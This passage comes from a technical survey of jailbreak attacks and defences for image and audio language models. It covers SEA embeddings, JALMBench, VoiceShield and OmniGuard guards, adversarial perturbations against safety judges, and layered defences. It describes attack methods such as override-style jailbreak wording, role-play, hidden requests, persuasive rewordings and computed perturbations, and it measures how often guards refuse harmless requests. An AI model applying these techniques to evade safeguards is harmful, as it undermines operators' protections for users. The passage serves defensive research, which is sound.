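On JailBreakV, by contrast, the smaller LLaVA model responded safely 95.8% of the time after safety training on text alone, compared with 81.9% after training on the image-text data. Where the harmful content appears therefore explains much of the disagreement between Chakraborty and Xu.

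Text training worked best on Qwen2-VL, where it achieved about 83% of the safety improvement that image-text training did, compared with about 50% and 31% on the two LLaVA models. The reason is unclear. Qwen2-VL may match pictures to words more closely, or it may have become more cautious about everything. Its score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, fell from 53.8 to 46.5 after text training and to 30.3 after image-text training, which improved safety by a further 11 points.

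Text training can also work indirectly when the harm is in the picture. One prompt in Jailbreak in Pieces uses harmless-sounding text to ask the model to identify the objects shown and explain how to make them. In an example from Chakraborty and colleagues, the model trained by unlearning first named the drug equipment and then declined to help. Naming the equipment put the harm into text, where the model's training applied. A model that answers without naming the object would not get this second chance to refuse.

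Models can still respond unsafely when a caption replaces the picture, so poorly matched features are not the only obstacle. Hu and colleagues made this replacement in 200 VLSBench questions. Qwen2-VL's rate of safe responses rose only from 16.0% to 22.5%, and InternVL2.5's fell from 17.0% to 11.5%. Llama 3.1, a text-only model, responded safely to 33.5% of the captioned questions. Some captions may have left out the dangerous detail, but the low rates suggest that these models also have trouble inferring a harmful purpose from two pieces of information that seem harmless separately. Developers could try to teach this inference with text examples that split a harmful request between a description and a question.

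The gap persists in newer models. Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 the same unsafe pictures with either an openly harmful or a neutrally worded question. In the layers that control refusal, the models' activations represented the subject of the request similarly in both versions, but their tendency toward refusal differed sharply. Harmful words received 16.2% of the models' attention to text, while harmful parts of pictures received only 3.0% of their attention to the image. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because a picture usually contributes many more vectors than a short question. The experiment tested the models' existing safety, without adding text-only training.

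### SEA: artificial embeddings in place of harmful media

Lu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SEA*, start from written data but make the harm arrive through the other input. An embedding here means the set of vectors that the encoder would produce for an image, video or recording. SEA computes these vectors directly, so the developer needs no harmful media:

1. A language model finds the harmful phrase in a written request and replaces it. "How do I make a bomb?" becomes "How do I make this product?"
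2. The developer runs a blank image, a blank video or silence through the encoder and uses the output as the starting embedding z.
3. With the whole model frozen, the developer adjusts z until the model describes it as showing the missing phrase. A second question asks about style, with a randomly chosen answer, to make the embeddings more varied.
4. The developer trains the model to give a safe answer when it receives z together with the rewritten request.

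Let q₁ and q₂ be the questions about content and style, with desired answers y₁ and y₂. The third step solves:

minimise over z: −½ · [ log p(y₁ | q₁, C(z)) + log p(y₂ | q₂, C(z)) ]

SafeMLLM also trains on computed vectors, but it chooses them to make the model comply with harmful requests, whereas SEA chooses vectors that the model describes as a particular harmful thing. They need not look or sound like anything to a person.

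Lu and colleagues used 3,000 written examples, 2,000 of them harmful. Computing each embedding took 12 to 24 seconds on one consumer graphics card, and computing 3,000 for LLaVA-1.5 would take about 20 hours. The computation succeeded for at least 93% of examples. When the researchers reworded the question about content, LLaVA-1.5 still gave the intended description 88% of the time and Qwen2-Audio 97%, but Qwen2-VL only 70%.

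The two kinds of safety training tested were refusal examples and preference training on pairs of good and bad answers. The next table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on the hardest version of each test, with a general ability score beside it. The attacks use a generated picture with the harmful phrase written on it, a generated video that ends with the written phrase, and a recording in which noise precedes the spoken phrase. The models are LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2-Audio.

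| Training | Image attack | MME score | Video attack | MVBench (%) | Audio attack | AIR-Bench speech (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8 | 1,486 | 69.2 | 63.6 | 34.3 | 5.47 |
| Refusal examples, text | 37.7 | 1,157 | 13.5 | 61.9 | 16.5 | 5.58 |
| Refusal examples, SEA | 2.7 | 1,114 | 0.2 | 62.3 | 1.8 | 4.87 |
| Preferences, text | 52.8 | 1,433 | 14.0 | 62.7 | 35.6 | 5.58 |
| Preferences, SEA | 23.2 | 1,463 | 6.4 | 63.0 | 4.2 | 5.57 |

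Text training carried over best to video and least reliably to sound. When the recording contained just the harmful phrase, refusal examples in text lowered attack success only from 24.1% to 21.4%, while SEA lowered it to 1.7%. The text preference data gave no protection when the recording also contained noise.

SEA with refusal examples blocked the most attacks, but LLaVA-1.5 lost a quarter of its MME score and Qwen2-Audio became noticeably worse at speech tasks. Text-only refusal examples lowered LLaVA's MME score by a similar amount, so the embeddings are not the main cause of that drop. Lu and colleagues recommend preference training because it preserved general ability much better, although it let more attacks through.

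SEA also did better than training on VLGuard's real pictures, which left attack success on images at 11.2%. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model may not recognise the harmful content of some real pictures, whereas SEA adjusts each embedding until the model's output identifies such content.

Part of SEA's advantage may come from the format of the tests. SEA's training prompts state that the image shows an activity or product and then ask about "this activity" or "this product". The attack prompts follow nearly the same pattern, so a model could learn to refuse the wording regardless of the picture. The general ability tests would not reveal this. Testing the model on harmless activities in the same format would be a better check.

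The improvement on video is also uncertain. For generated clips without writing, Lu and colleagues report attack success on the undefended model as 20.2% in one comparison and 64.4% in another. The comparison between text training and SEA is more reliable because both results come from the same set of tests.

### Discrete tokens and continuous features in audio models

Audio models pass sound to the language model either as discrete tokens or as continuous features. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that discrete tokens preserve more of the safety learned from text. The study gave 12 models 246 harmful requests in writing and in synthetic speech. The table shows attack success rates (%) for the ten open models, with no further attempt to evade refusal.

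| Model | Audio input | Written requests | Spoken requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | Continuous | 9.6 | 58.9 |
| VITA-1.0 | Continuous | 12.6 | 41.5 |
| Freeze-Omni | Continuous | 9.8 | 13.0 |
| DiVA | Continuous | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| VITA-1.5 | Continuous | 12.6 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Continuous | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| SALMONN | Continuous | 38.2 | 38.6 |
| GLM-4-Voice | Discrete | 18.7 | 19.5 |
| SpeechGPT | Discrete | 29.8 | 20.7 |
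| Spirit LM | Discrete | 56.1 | 27.2 |

The architectural analysis by Peng and colleagues covers only three models: LLaMA-Omni, Qwen2-Audio and GLM-4-Voice. They plotted each model's final-layer activations for harmless, harmful and persuasively reworded requests. In LLaMA-Omni, the written requests separated well by type, but the spoken ones all fell into one cluster. In Qwen2-Audio, the spoken requests did separate by type, and in GLM-4-Voice the written and spoken versions overlapped.

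These results are weak evidence for discrete tokens. Five of the seven continuous models have a gap of about three points or less between written and spoken requests. GLM-4-Voice has a similarly small gap in the table, but elsewhere Peng and colleagues give its success rate on spoken requests as 26.4%, which would make its gap larger than in any of those five. SpeechGPT and Spirit LM comply less often with spoken requests, which Peng and colleagues attribute to the models' poor performance on audio.

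Training seems to matter at least as much as the type of input. VITA-1.0 and VITA-1.5 both use continuous features, yet the gap shrank from 28.9 points in the first to 2.0 in the second. The two versions also have different language models. GLM-4-Voice combines discrete tokens with training on interleaved speech and text, so its results can't show the effect of each separately.

Even if text safety training carried over perfectly to other inputs, its weaknesses would carry over too. When Peng and colleagues made 40 persuasive versions of each request and counted an attack as successful if any version worked, the average success rate across all 12 models was 86.3% in writing and 90.4% in speech.

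Training on harmless data can also affect safety differently from one model to another. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) compares training on a filtered set of harmless spoken questions with training on their transcripts. With a quarter of the data, the share of harmful requests that succeeded against AF3, a continuous audio model, fell from 7.7% to 2.1% after training on text but rose to 20.2% after training on speech. In Qwen2.5-Omni, training on text usually reduced safety more than training on speech. The paper attributes the difference to how closely each model's audio features match its text features. A developer who adapts a model using only text therefore needs to test it with spoken requests, because its safety on them may not change in the same way as another model's.

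## Guard models and safety prompts: what they block and whom they refuse

Operators can also add a safety check around the model without editing its weights or activations. An input guard classifies each request before the main model runs and returns a fixed refusal if it rates the request unsafe. An output guard does the same with the finished answer. A safety prompt is a written instruction, sent with every request, that tells the main model what to refuse.

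Guard models and safety prompts are easy to install and change. An operator can add one to a model that is available only through a commercial service, and can revise the list of forbidden categories in many guards without retraining them. But these defences address only harmful requests and answers, and don't correct errors in the model's perception. If a perturbation makes the model misread a road sign, the wrong answer contains nothing unsafe, so it passes every check.

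Guard models and safety prompts depend on different components. An input guard for pictures or speech needs its own encoder or speech recogniser. An output guard can be an ordinary text classifier if the main model answers in text. A safety prompt relies on the main model to work out what the user is asking.

### One guard and one prompt on ten audio models

Feng and colleagues also compared an input guard, VoiceShield, with a safety prompt on their ten open audio models, which have 3 to 30 billion parameters. VoiceShield is a classifier built on Whisper. The safety prompt told the models to refuse requests for practical help with harmful, illegal or abusive acts, and to answer harmless requests normally, including educational, historical and fictional ones about sensitive topics.

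The tests added 100 harmless spoken requests to the 100 harmful ones. Three attacks changed the words. The first stated the harmful request openly but added typical jailbreak wording, such as an order to ignore previous rules. The second used role-play, and the third placed the request among unrelated harmless tasks. The other two attacks allowed 20 tries per request. One varied the speaker's voice and language, and the other edited the sound, such as by changing its pitch or adding an echo.

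The table gives average attack success rates and benign refusal rates in per cent.

| Test | No defence | Guard | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, spoken plainly | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Jailbreak wording | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Role-play | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| Hidden among harmless tasks | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
| Varied voices and languages | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |
| Edited sound | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
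| Mean of the five attacks | 28.0 | 19.0 | 7.7 |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1 | 30.7 | 46.1 |

The averages that Feng and colleagues print are lower, at 24.5%, 16.5% and 6.4%, because they include the plainly spoken requests.

The safety prompt blocks far more attacks than the guard, but with it the models refuse almost half of the harmless requests. On average, the guard lowers attack success by 9.0 points and raises refusals of harmless requests by 13.6, so attack success falls by about 0.66 points for each added point of refusals. The prompt lowers attack success by 20.3 points and raises refusals by 29.0, a ratio of 0.70. Because the two ratios are so close, these averages don't really support Feng and colleagues' description of the guard as the more precise defence.

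Ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals than this, because some of the harmless requests involve sensitive subjects. A request for a story whose main character uses heroin, for example, is more likely to be wrongly refused than a question about the weather.

### What triggers the guard

VoiceShield seems to respond to jailbreak wording much more than to harmful intent. Without the guard, Voxtral-Small, one of the ten models, complied with 74 of the 100 requests that used such wording. With the guard, it complied with one, so the guard must have blocked at least 73.

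The guard blocked far fewer of the plainly spoken requests. When Feng and colleagues measured response times, all ten models rejected 87 of the 200 plain requests with the guard in place, and the guard itself was responsible for 46% of these rejections, or about 40. The refusal rates of individual models suggest that 13 to 17 of those 40 requests were harmless and roughly 25 were harmful. The guard therefore blocked about a quarter of the harmful plain requests and about one in seven of the harmless ones.

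This matters more when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests on sensitive subjects, of which 100 are harmful. At these rates the guard would block about 25 of the harmful requests and nearly 1,400 of the others, so more than 98% of the requests it blocked would be legitimate.

The guard model, VoiceShield, made almost no difference against varied voices. Language may be part of the reason, since only about 14% of those recordings were in English, but Feng and colleagues don't report the guard's results by language. Language can't be the whole explanation, because the guard also did little against the edited recordings, which were all in English. When an attacker can try repeatedly, the guard also has to block every version that the model would answer. The safety prompt still applies when a recording gets past the guard, and it probably works better because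 it acts on whatever request the main model has extracted from the recording.

### The same prompt on different models

The averages hide large differences. Each cell in the next table gives the mean success rate of the five attacks, then the benign refusal rate, both in per cent.

| Model | No defence | Guard | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDashengLM | 35.8 / 5 | 24.0 / 22 | 12.4 / 14 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 21.2 / 14 | 15.0 / 26 | 5.2 / 26 |
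| Qwen3-Omni | 16.4 / 25 | 10.0 / 37 | 4.4 / 40 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 26.8 / 6 | 20.8 / 23 | 1.2 / 53 |
| Voxtral-Small | 61.0 / 1 | 35.2 / 14 | 20.6 / 51 |

On MiDashengLM, the safety prompt blocks more attacks than the guard model and causes fewer refusals of harmless requests. On Fun-Audio-Chat, the prompt blocks many more attacks than the guard, with the same number of harmless requests refused. On Audio Flamingo 3, the prompt blocks almost all of these attacks, but the model then refuses more than half of the harmless requests, even though the prompt explicitly instructs it to answer them.

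A safety prompt can also make a model less safe. With the prompt, Voxtral-Small complied with 50% of harmful requests hidden among harmless tasks, up from 39%. On the smaller of two MOSS-Audio models, the success rate of attacks that varied the voice rose from 12% to 22%. That model was a poor candidate for either defence, since it already refused 56% of harmless requests without one. Operators can't assume that a prompt that worked on one model will have the same effect on another.

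### Response times

The guard takes 0.14 seconds to run. For requests that all ten models rejected, the guard reduced the average total time from 2.79 to 1.96 seconds, because a blocked request never reaches the main model. The safety prompt reduced it to 2.38 seconds by making refusals shorter. These totals include the time Feng and colleagues needed to grade each answer, which a live service wouldn't need.

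For requests that all ten models answered, the average time rose from 6.35 seconds without a defence to 6.57 with the guard. Most of the increase not due to the guard itself probably arises because the two averages cover different sets of requests. All the models answered 23 requests without a defence but only 14 with the guard, and the answers to those 14 were somewhat longer. With the safety prompt, the average fell to 4.45 seconds, but all ten models answered only two of the 200 requests, so this result is more informative about refusals than about speed.

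### Filtering answers instead of requests

For JALMBench, Peng and colleagues tested two output guards (Llama Guard 3 and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety service) and three safety prompts on 12 audio models. The guards checked only the text of the answers, because the researchers found that a speech recogniser couldn't reliably transcribe recordings that attackers had edited. The prompts came from earlier work on images, with words such as "image" replaced by "audio".

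The table shows average attack success over plainly spoken harmful requests and eight attacks, alongside accuracy on 455 spoken multiple-choice questions about general knowledge.

| Defence | Attack success (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 (answers) | 35.7 | 40.2 |
| Azure (answers) | 43.1 | 40.1 |
| AdaShield prompt | 34.1 | 34.0 |
| FigStep prompt | 40.5 | 38.0 |
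| JailbreakBench prompt | 43.7 | 38.1 |

The best prompt, AdaShield, lowered attack success by 19.6 points, and the best guard, Llama Guard, lowered it by 18.0. Peng and colleagues recommend filtering answers because it hardly affects accuracy. But their test was unlikely to show a loss of accuracy, because the models had to answer with only the correct option, and an output guard is unlikely to block a single letter. The result doesn't show how often Llama Guard would block a legitimate answer about medication or crime.

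AdaShield is a safety prompt that tells the model to check the audio for signs of danger before following any instruction, and to answer "I am sorry" if it finds them. It reduced accuracy mainly in a few models. DiVA's accuracy dropped from 36.0% to 9.7% and Qwen2-Audio's from 44.2% to 25.3%. VITA-1.5 lost only about four points of accuracy, and its attack success rate fell from 57.5% to 28.2%.

An output guard has a clear advantage over a guard like VoiceShield because an accent or an echo can't disguise a written answer. The attacker has to change what the model writes. Llama Guard cut the success rate of plainly spoken harmful requests from 21.5% to 0.4%. But when attackers used persuasive rewordings and had 40 tries per request, it cut the success rate only from 90.4% to 82.1%.

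The JALMBench tests included two commercial models, both now well behind the current ones. AdaShield lowered average attack success from 35.2% to 19.7% on GPT-4o-Audio and from 61.7% to 20.7% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, while accuracy fell by 4.6 and 1.3 points respectively. These capable models evidently lost less accuracy from the extra instruction than DiVA or Qwen2-Audio did. Outside testers can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from the company's own filter, so the "undefended" rates may include some protection. Feng and colleagues tested no commercial systems and caution that those systems' safety layers may differ substantially from their own setup.

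### Harms that a transcript leaves out

Converting speech to text lets an operator reuse a text guard, but some harms don't appear in the words. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) lists threatening sounds without speech, a cloned voice of a public figure, and sexual content spoken in a child's voice. In the last case, the same sentence might be acceptable from an adult, so neither the transcript nor the voice alone is enough to classify the recording.

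AudioGuard therefore has two branches. One detects sounds and features of the speaker from the waveform, and the other transcribes the speech and classifies the text. A final step combines the two according to the service's rules. A voice-cloning company, for instance, may care most about whose voice it is, while a chat assistant depends more on the words. Kang and colleagues report about 15% higher accuracy than Gemini 3 used as a guard, with nearly half the latency.

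They also built a test set of more than 10,000 recordings in 17 languages. It includes harmless recordings with alarming features, such as sirens in a film or dangerous words in a history lesson. A guard that reacts to such features alone would do badly on these recordings, so they test over-refusal better than general-knowledge questions do.

### One guard for text, images, video and sound

Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, trained a single guard model for text, images, video and sound. They started from Qwen2.5-Omni, a general model that already accepts all four, and made versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each of the more than 210,000 training examples has a safety label, any categories of harm, and a short explanation. Larger models wrote the explanations after receiving the correct label.

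OmniGuard also outputs a label, the categories and an explanation. Zhu and colleagues trained another version on labels alone to isolate the effect of the explanations. The next table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's average F1 scores, which here reflect both missed harm and false alarms.

| Input | Before safety training | Labels only | Labels and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 66.6 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
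| Images | 56.3 | 74.0 | 75.2 |
| Video | 66.5 | 79.8 | 81.4 |
| Sound | 54.8 | 63.7 | 65.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from the labels. The explanations add one or two points, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that writing them makes the guard slower than one that returns only a label. The explanations seem more useful when an input combines two types of data. Training on labels alone reduced accuracy on video-text and audio-text pairs, while training with explanations improved it on both.

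OmniGuard's average score for sound combines very different results. It scored 87.8 on written prompts that Zhu and colleagues had converted to synthetic speech, but only 43.7 on MuTox, a collection of toxic speech. A high score on synthetic speech is therefore weak evidence of how well a guard will handle real recordings.

Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's guard for conversations about images, scored zero on the image tests because it classified every picture as safe. Those tests presented pictures without a conversation. A guard can evidently fail completely on a kind of input that its developers didn't train it to handle.

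### Leaving one type of input out of training

Zhu and colleagues also trained versions of OmniGuard on three types of input and tested them on the fourth. This resembles the attempts to carry safety from text to other inputs, but OmniGuard only has to classify the content, not refuse it during a conversation.

| Input tested | F1, type included in training | F1, type left out |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 |
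| Images | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Sound | 64.6 | 65.1 |

Zhu and colleagues give averages of 81.8 and 79.4, which omit sound. With sound included, the averages are 77.5 and 75.8, so leaving a type out still lowers the average by less than two points. The text scores are far above the complete model's 77.2 on text but close to its accuracy of 88.0%, so two columns may have been swapped.

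The result is encouraging for developers who lack harmful examples of one input type. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 56.3 on images before any safety training and 76.8 after training only on the other types. However, the omitted types weren't entirely new, because the underlying model had already learned to process all four. The types also overlap, since a video is a series of images and half of the sound test consisted of written prompts read aloud. Performance on these spoken prompts got worse when Zhu and colleagues left text out of training. The experiment shows that a safety classifier can transfer between inputs that the model already represents in similar ways, but it didn't test a type of input that the base model had never processed.

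None of these tests involved an attacker who computes a perturbation against the guard.

### Perturbations aimed at the guard

A guard that accepts images has an encoder, which can have the same weakness as the main model's. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes how Meta found this in its own guard, Llama Guard 3 Vision, in 2024. A PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 raised the share of harmful content that the guard misclassified from 21% to 70%. Meta recommended adversarial training before deployment.

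Newer models used as safety judges have the same problem. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, perturbed 750 unsafe images by up to 8/255 and asked models to rate their safety from 0 to 100. Qwen2.5-VL's average score rose from 27.9 to 83.3 with a short rating prompt, and from 11.2 to 54.9 with a detailed safety policy. Random noise of the same strength raised these scores by 5.2 and 0.1 points, so the adversarial pattern caused most of the change. LLaVA-1.5 was a poor judge even of the unperturbed images, which it gave average scores of 78.1 with the short prompt and 71.3 with the detailed policy.

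Specialised training didn't remove the weakness. PerspectiveVision and LLaVA-Reward are safety evaluators built from LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL. Wang and colleagues computed perturbations on general models from the same two families, then submitted the perturbed images to the evaluators. Average safety scores rose from 26.5 to 60.7 and from 34.8 to 61.7. An attacker who knows which public model a guard came from may therefore not need the guard's own weights to prepare an attack.

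The same approach had little effect on GPT-5, a dissimilar commercial model. Perturbations generated with Qwen2.5-VL raised GPT-5's scores by less than one point, and the test measured image quality, not safety.

Attackers can also make a guard refuse harmless requests. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, perturbed ordinary photographs so that guards would reject them. Someone could post such pictures online, and anyone who later used one in a harmless request would get a refusal. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, this worked in 76% to 86% of cases on four open guards, even though the attacker didn't know what the user would ask. The guards had rejected almost none of the clean photographs.

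Cleaning the image first gave only partial protection. In a test on Llama Guard 3 Vision with a perturbation size of 8/255, JPEG compression lowered the attack's success rate from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing lowered it to 61.4%. Changing the guard worked much better. Images computed against one guard fooled another less than 4% of the time, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the guards' different encoders. This fits the earlier finding that attack images work mainly on models with the same encoder. A guard built on the main model's encoder is therefore risky, because a single perturbation can change the features that both models use.

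The same concern applies to speech. VoiceShield and Qwen2-Audio's encoder both build on Whisper, and the perturbations in the SPIRIT experiments garbled Whisper's transcripts too. A guard that works from a garbled transcript could miss the word that makes a request dangerous. Feng and colleagues didn't use computed perturbations, so their results don't show how often this would happen with VoiceShield.

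## Combining defences and testing them against an informed attacker

Cleaning the input or hardening the encoder does little against semantic attacks, and a guard that looks for harmful content doesn't correct a misread picture. An operator worried about both problems may therefore combine defences at two stages. The benefit depends on how often one defence catches what the other misses, and on whether it still does so when the attacker knows about both.

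### When two defences add up

Suppose an input filter misses 20% of attacks and a guard also misses 20%. The share that gets past both is:

P(both miss) = P(filter misses) × P(guard misses, given that the filter missed)

Suppose a filter and a guard each miss 20% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the guard misses 20% of what the filter lets through, and 4% of attacks succeed. If they fail on the same inputs, the guard adds nothing and 20% succeed. If their failures partly overlap, so that the guard misses, for example, 60% of what the filter lets through, 12% succeed.

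Two defences can also do better than independence predicts. Suppose a test collection is half perturbations and half semantic attacks. The filter stops every perturbation but misses 40% of the semantic attacks, while the guard stops every semantic attack but misses 40% of the perturbations. Each misses 20% overall, but together they stop every attack in the collection. They might still fail against an attack that combines a perturbation with disguised wording.

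Refusals of harmless requests also add up, because either defence can block a request on its own. If each defence independently refuses 10% of harmless requests, together they refuse 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. The total is 10% if both refuse the same requests and 20% if they never refuse the same one. Ideally, two defences would miss different attacks but refuse the same harmless requests. This is difficult because two checks that react to the same sensitive words will probably also miss the same disguised attacks.

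Multiplying the two defences' miss rates estimates how often attacks from a fixed collection will get past both. An informed attacker searches for an input that gets past both, and average miss rates don't show whether one exists. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences for text models, with attack success rates above 90% for most of them. Most of the original tests had reported attack success rates near zero. They found that stacking more detectors didn't solve the problem, but still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

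### Repeated attempts

An attack that rarely works can still succeed if the attacker keeps trying. With a 2% chance per try, the chance of at least one success in n independent tries is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

If each try has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent tries has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Halving the chance per try to 1% still leaves a 63% chance. To keep the total below 10%, the operator would have to reduce the chance per try to about 0.1% or limit the number of tries. With five tries at 2% each, the attacker succeeds about 10% of the time.

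An attacker can retry quickly. Feng and colleagues took an average of 10.7 seconds per request for spoken attacks with typical jailbreak wording, which included rewriting the request, synthesising the speech, getting the model's answer and grading it. At that speed, 100 tries take about 18 minutes.

In practice, repeated attempts are seldom fully independent. If 2% of harmful requests always work and the rest never do, repeating a request does not change the result. Random defences are particularly vulnerable to repetition because, when the operator adds fresh noise each time, an attacker can resubmit the same file and get a new draw.

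### Why a robust encoder doesn't protect a weak one

Another way to combine defences is to run two encoders and give the language model both sets of features. Malik and colleagues tried this with LLaVA. The table shows captioning scores on COCO photographs and accuracy in reading text from clean images. The attack uses one correct caption per image and is weaker than the strongest attack in their other tests.

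| Encoder | Captioning, clean | Captioning, attacked at 8/255 | Reading text, clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 8.4 | 44.1 |
| FARE | 117.9 | 46.7 | 32.7 |
| AdvXL-G | 110.4 | 75.6 | 24.3 |
| AdvXL-G and CLIP | 125.9 | 10.9 | 46.2 |
| AdvXL-G and FARE | 116.8 | 49.3 | 33.3 |
| AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H | 108.9 | 77.1 | 24.6 |

Each pair of encoders is about as robust as its weaker member. Adding CLIP to AdvXL-G nearly doubles accuracy in reading text but removes almost all the protection. Adding AdvXL-H, which is about as robust as AdvXL-G, raises the captioning score under attack by only 1.5 points and slightly lowers average question-answering accuracy.

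Suppose, for example, that the model answers correctly when the score a + b is above zero, where a comes from the robust encoder and b from CLIP. Both are 3 on a clean picture. A perturbation can lower a by at most 1 but can lower b by 10. With the robust encoder alone, the score can fall only to 2, so the answer stays correct. With both encoders, it can fall to 6 − 11 = −5, which makes the answer wrong.

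An attacker has to defeat every one of a series of successive checks, but can defeat CLIP and the language model together by corrupting only CLIP's features. Training on clean images also doesn't teach the language model to discount those features when they are corrupted. On clean images, the two models together score close to CLIP alone, which suggests that the language model relies heavily on CLIP's features.

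Pairing encoders may still help when there is no attacker. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are absent from an image, adding CLIP raised AdvXL-G's average F1 score from 82.4 to 86.3, but adding FARE instead lowered it to 78.7.

### Measured combinations

Few studies measure a perception-stage defence and a language-model defence separately and together. *BlueSuffix* contains one of the clearest comparisons. The paper combines a safety prompt with DiffPure, an image purifier that adds noise to a picture and then uses an image-generating diffusion model to remove the noise step by step.

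The next table gives attack success rates from *BlueSuffix* (2024) for LLaVA-1.5. The last column is calculated, and shows the result expected if the two defences worked independently. For example, if purification leaves 60% of successful attacks working and the prompt leaves 45%, the two together should leave 27%.

| Attack | What it changes | Neither | Purification | Safety prompt | Both | Both, if independent |
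|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP | Image | 75.0 | 45.0 | 34.0 | 19.0 | 20.4 |
| VAA | Image | 57.5 | 42.5 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 37.0 |
| GCG | Text | 60.0 | 59.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.7 |
| AutoDAN | Text | 80.0 | 80.0 | 27.0 | 25.0 | 27.0 |
| BAP | Image and text | 61.0 | 32.5 | 28.4 | 11.8 | 15.1 |

On this model the two defences behave almost independently, and against BAP they do slightly better together than they would if they were independent. As expected, purification adds nothing against the text attacks.

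Results on other models are less encouraging. With both defences in place, 16.1% of BAP attacks still succeeded on MiniGPT-4 and 19.3% on InstructBLIP, about twice the rate expected if the defences worked independently. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older commercial model, BAP succeeded 2.7% of the time with purification, 2.2% with the prompt and 2.9% with both. In one test of VAA on Gemini, purification alone stopped every attack, but 12.5% succeeded once the prompt was added. That increase is apparently five requests out of 40, so it may be due to chance, but an operator can't assume that a second defence will help.

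The defences moderately reduced LLaVA's performance on harmless requests. It answered 81.6% of 500 ordinary prompts adequately without a defence, 78.8% with purification, 74.8% with the safety prompt and 74.0% with both. The safety prompt caused most of the loss. These were general prompts with harmless images, so the test is weak evidence about refusals on sensitive subjects.

The full BlueSuffix system replaces the fixed safety prompt with two language models. One rewrites the user's text, and a smaller one adds a short hint that steers the main model towards a safe answer. This lowered BAP's success rate on LLaVA to 4.7% and that of the other four attacks to zero. Rewriting without the hint sometimes made an attack stronger, even with image purification, perhaps because the rewritten request was clearer and more detailed. Training the hint writer without the purifiers also made it do more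 harm to ordinary use. An operator who installs only one part of the system may therefore get quite different results.

*CoDefend* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pairing. An image-editing model is trained on pairs of attacked and clean pictures so that it learns to remove adversarial noise specifically. A language model, trained on prefixes optimised on purified images, then writes a protective prefix for the user's question. Fitting the second defence to the first one's output seems sensible, but it makes it harder to measure what each contributes.

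The order in which researchers add defences can also distort how much each one appears to contribute. *Tit-for-Tat* (2025) describes safety instructions placed in the image and in the text. The image instruction alone lowered average attack success on MM-SafetyBench by 71.7 points, to 9.3%. Adding the text instruction removed about 60% of what remained, but this was a drop of only 5.6 points because the rate was already low. A fair comparison would report results with neither defence, each one alone, and both.

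Written warnings may also need a robust encoder to help much. Malik and colleagues added prompts telling LLaVA that someone might have altered the image, or certainly had. With ordinary CLIP, these warnings barely helped under the strongest attack, although earlier work had reported improvements under a weaker attack. With robust encoders, the same warnings gave additional protection. Similarly, adversarial training improved LLaVA's later stages only when the encoder was already robust.

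Proposals for layered defence often go beyond what these measurements cover. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking whether altered copies of an input give consistent results, reviewing answers before release, and adding attacks to preference training. Each part is plausible, but the BlueSuffix results show that the benefit of a combination can vary greatly between models.

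### How hidden gradients make a defence look strong

PGD follows the gradient of the loss. If a defence makes that gradient zero, random or misleading, PGD can fail even when a successful perturbation exists.

Suppose an operator rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to a value of 0.44 still gives 0.4 after rounding, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move. But raising the value by 0.02, to 0.46, makes it round to 0.5. That change is well within a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, but the encoder receives a change of 0.1. The defence therefore looks perfect when tested with PGD, even though it has amplified the perturbation.

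Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this problem "obfuscated gradients" in 2018 and found that it made several published defences for image classifiers seem stronger than they were.

Several defences for multimodal models contain steps that could hide gradients. SmoothGuard selects an answer by clustering, SPIRIT selects the neurons with the highest scores, and the gate in MARS switches steering on or off abruptly. Diffusion purification runs a long random calculation whose gradient is noisy and takes a lot of computing to obtain. The failure of an ordinary PGD attack is therefore poor evidence that these defences are strong, although the steps themselves don't prove that the defences are weak.

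Some results are warning signs of a faulty attack:

- Success falls when the attacker gets a larger budget or more steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- Random changes succeed where computed ones fail.
- The attack fails even with an unlimited budget, which would let the attacker replace the whole picture.

Two results from earlier sections match these signs. LLaVA with ordinary CLIP gave fewer toxic answers at a larger budget, and PGD in the SARSteer tests did worse than no perturbation. Hidden gradients may not be the cause, since too few steps or a badly chosen step size can have the same effect.

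Trying several attack methods helps rule out such faults. Malik and colleagues attacked their most robust LLaVA with two other methods and got results consistent with those of their PGD-based attack. Testers should also include a method that needs no gradients, because a defence that hides gradients could defeat all the methods that rely on them.

### A fair test

A test against an informed attacker should meet at least these conditions:

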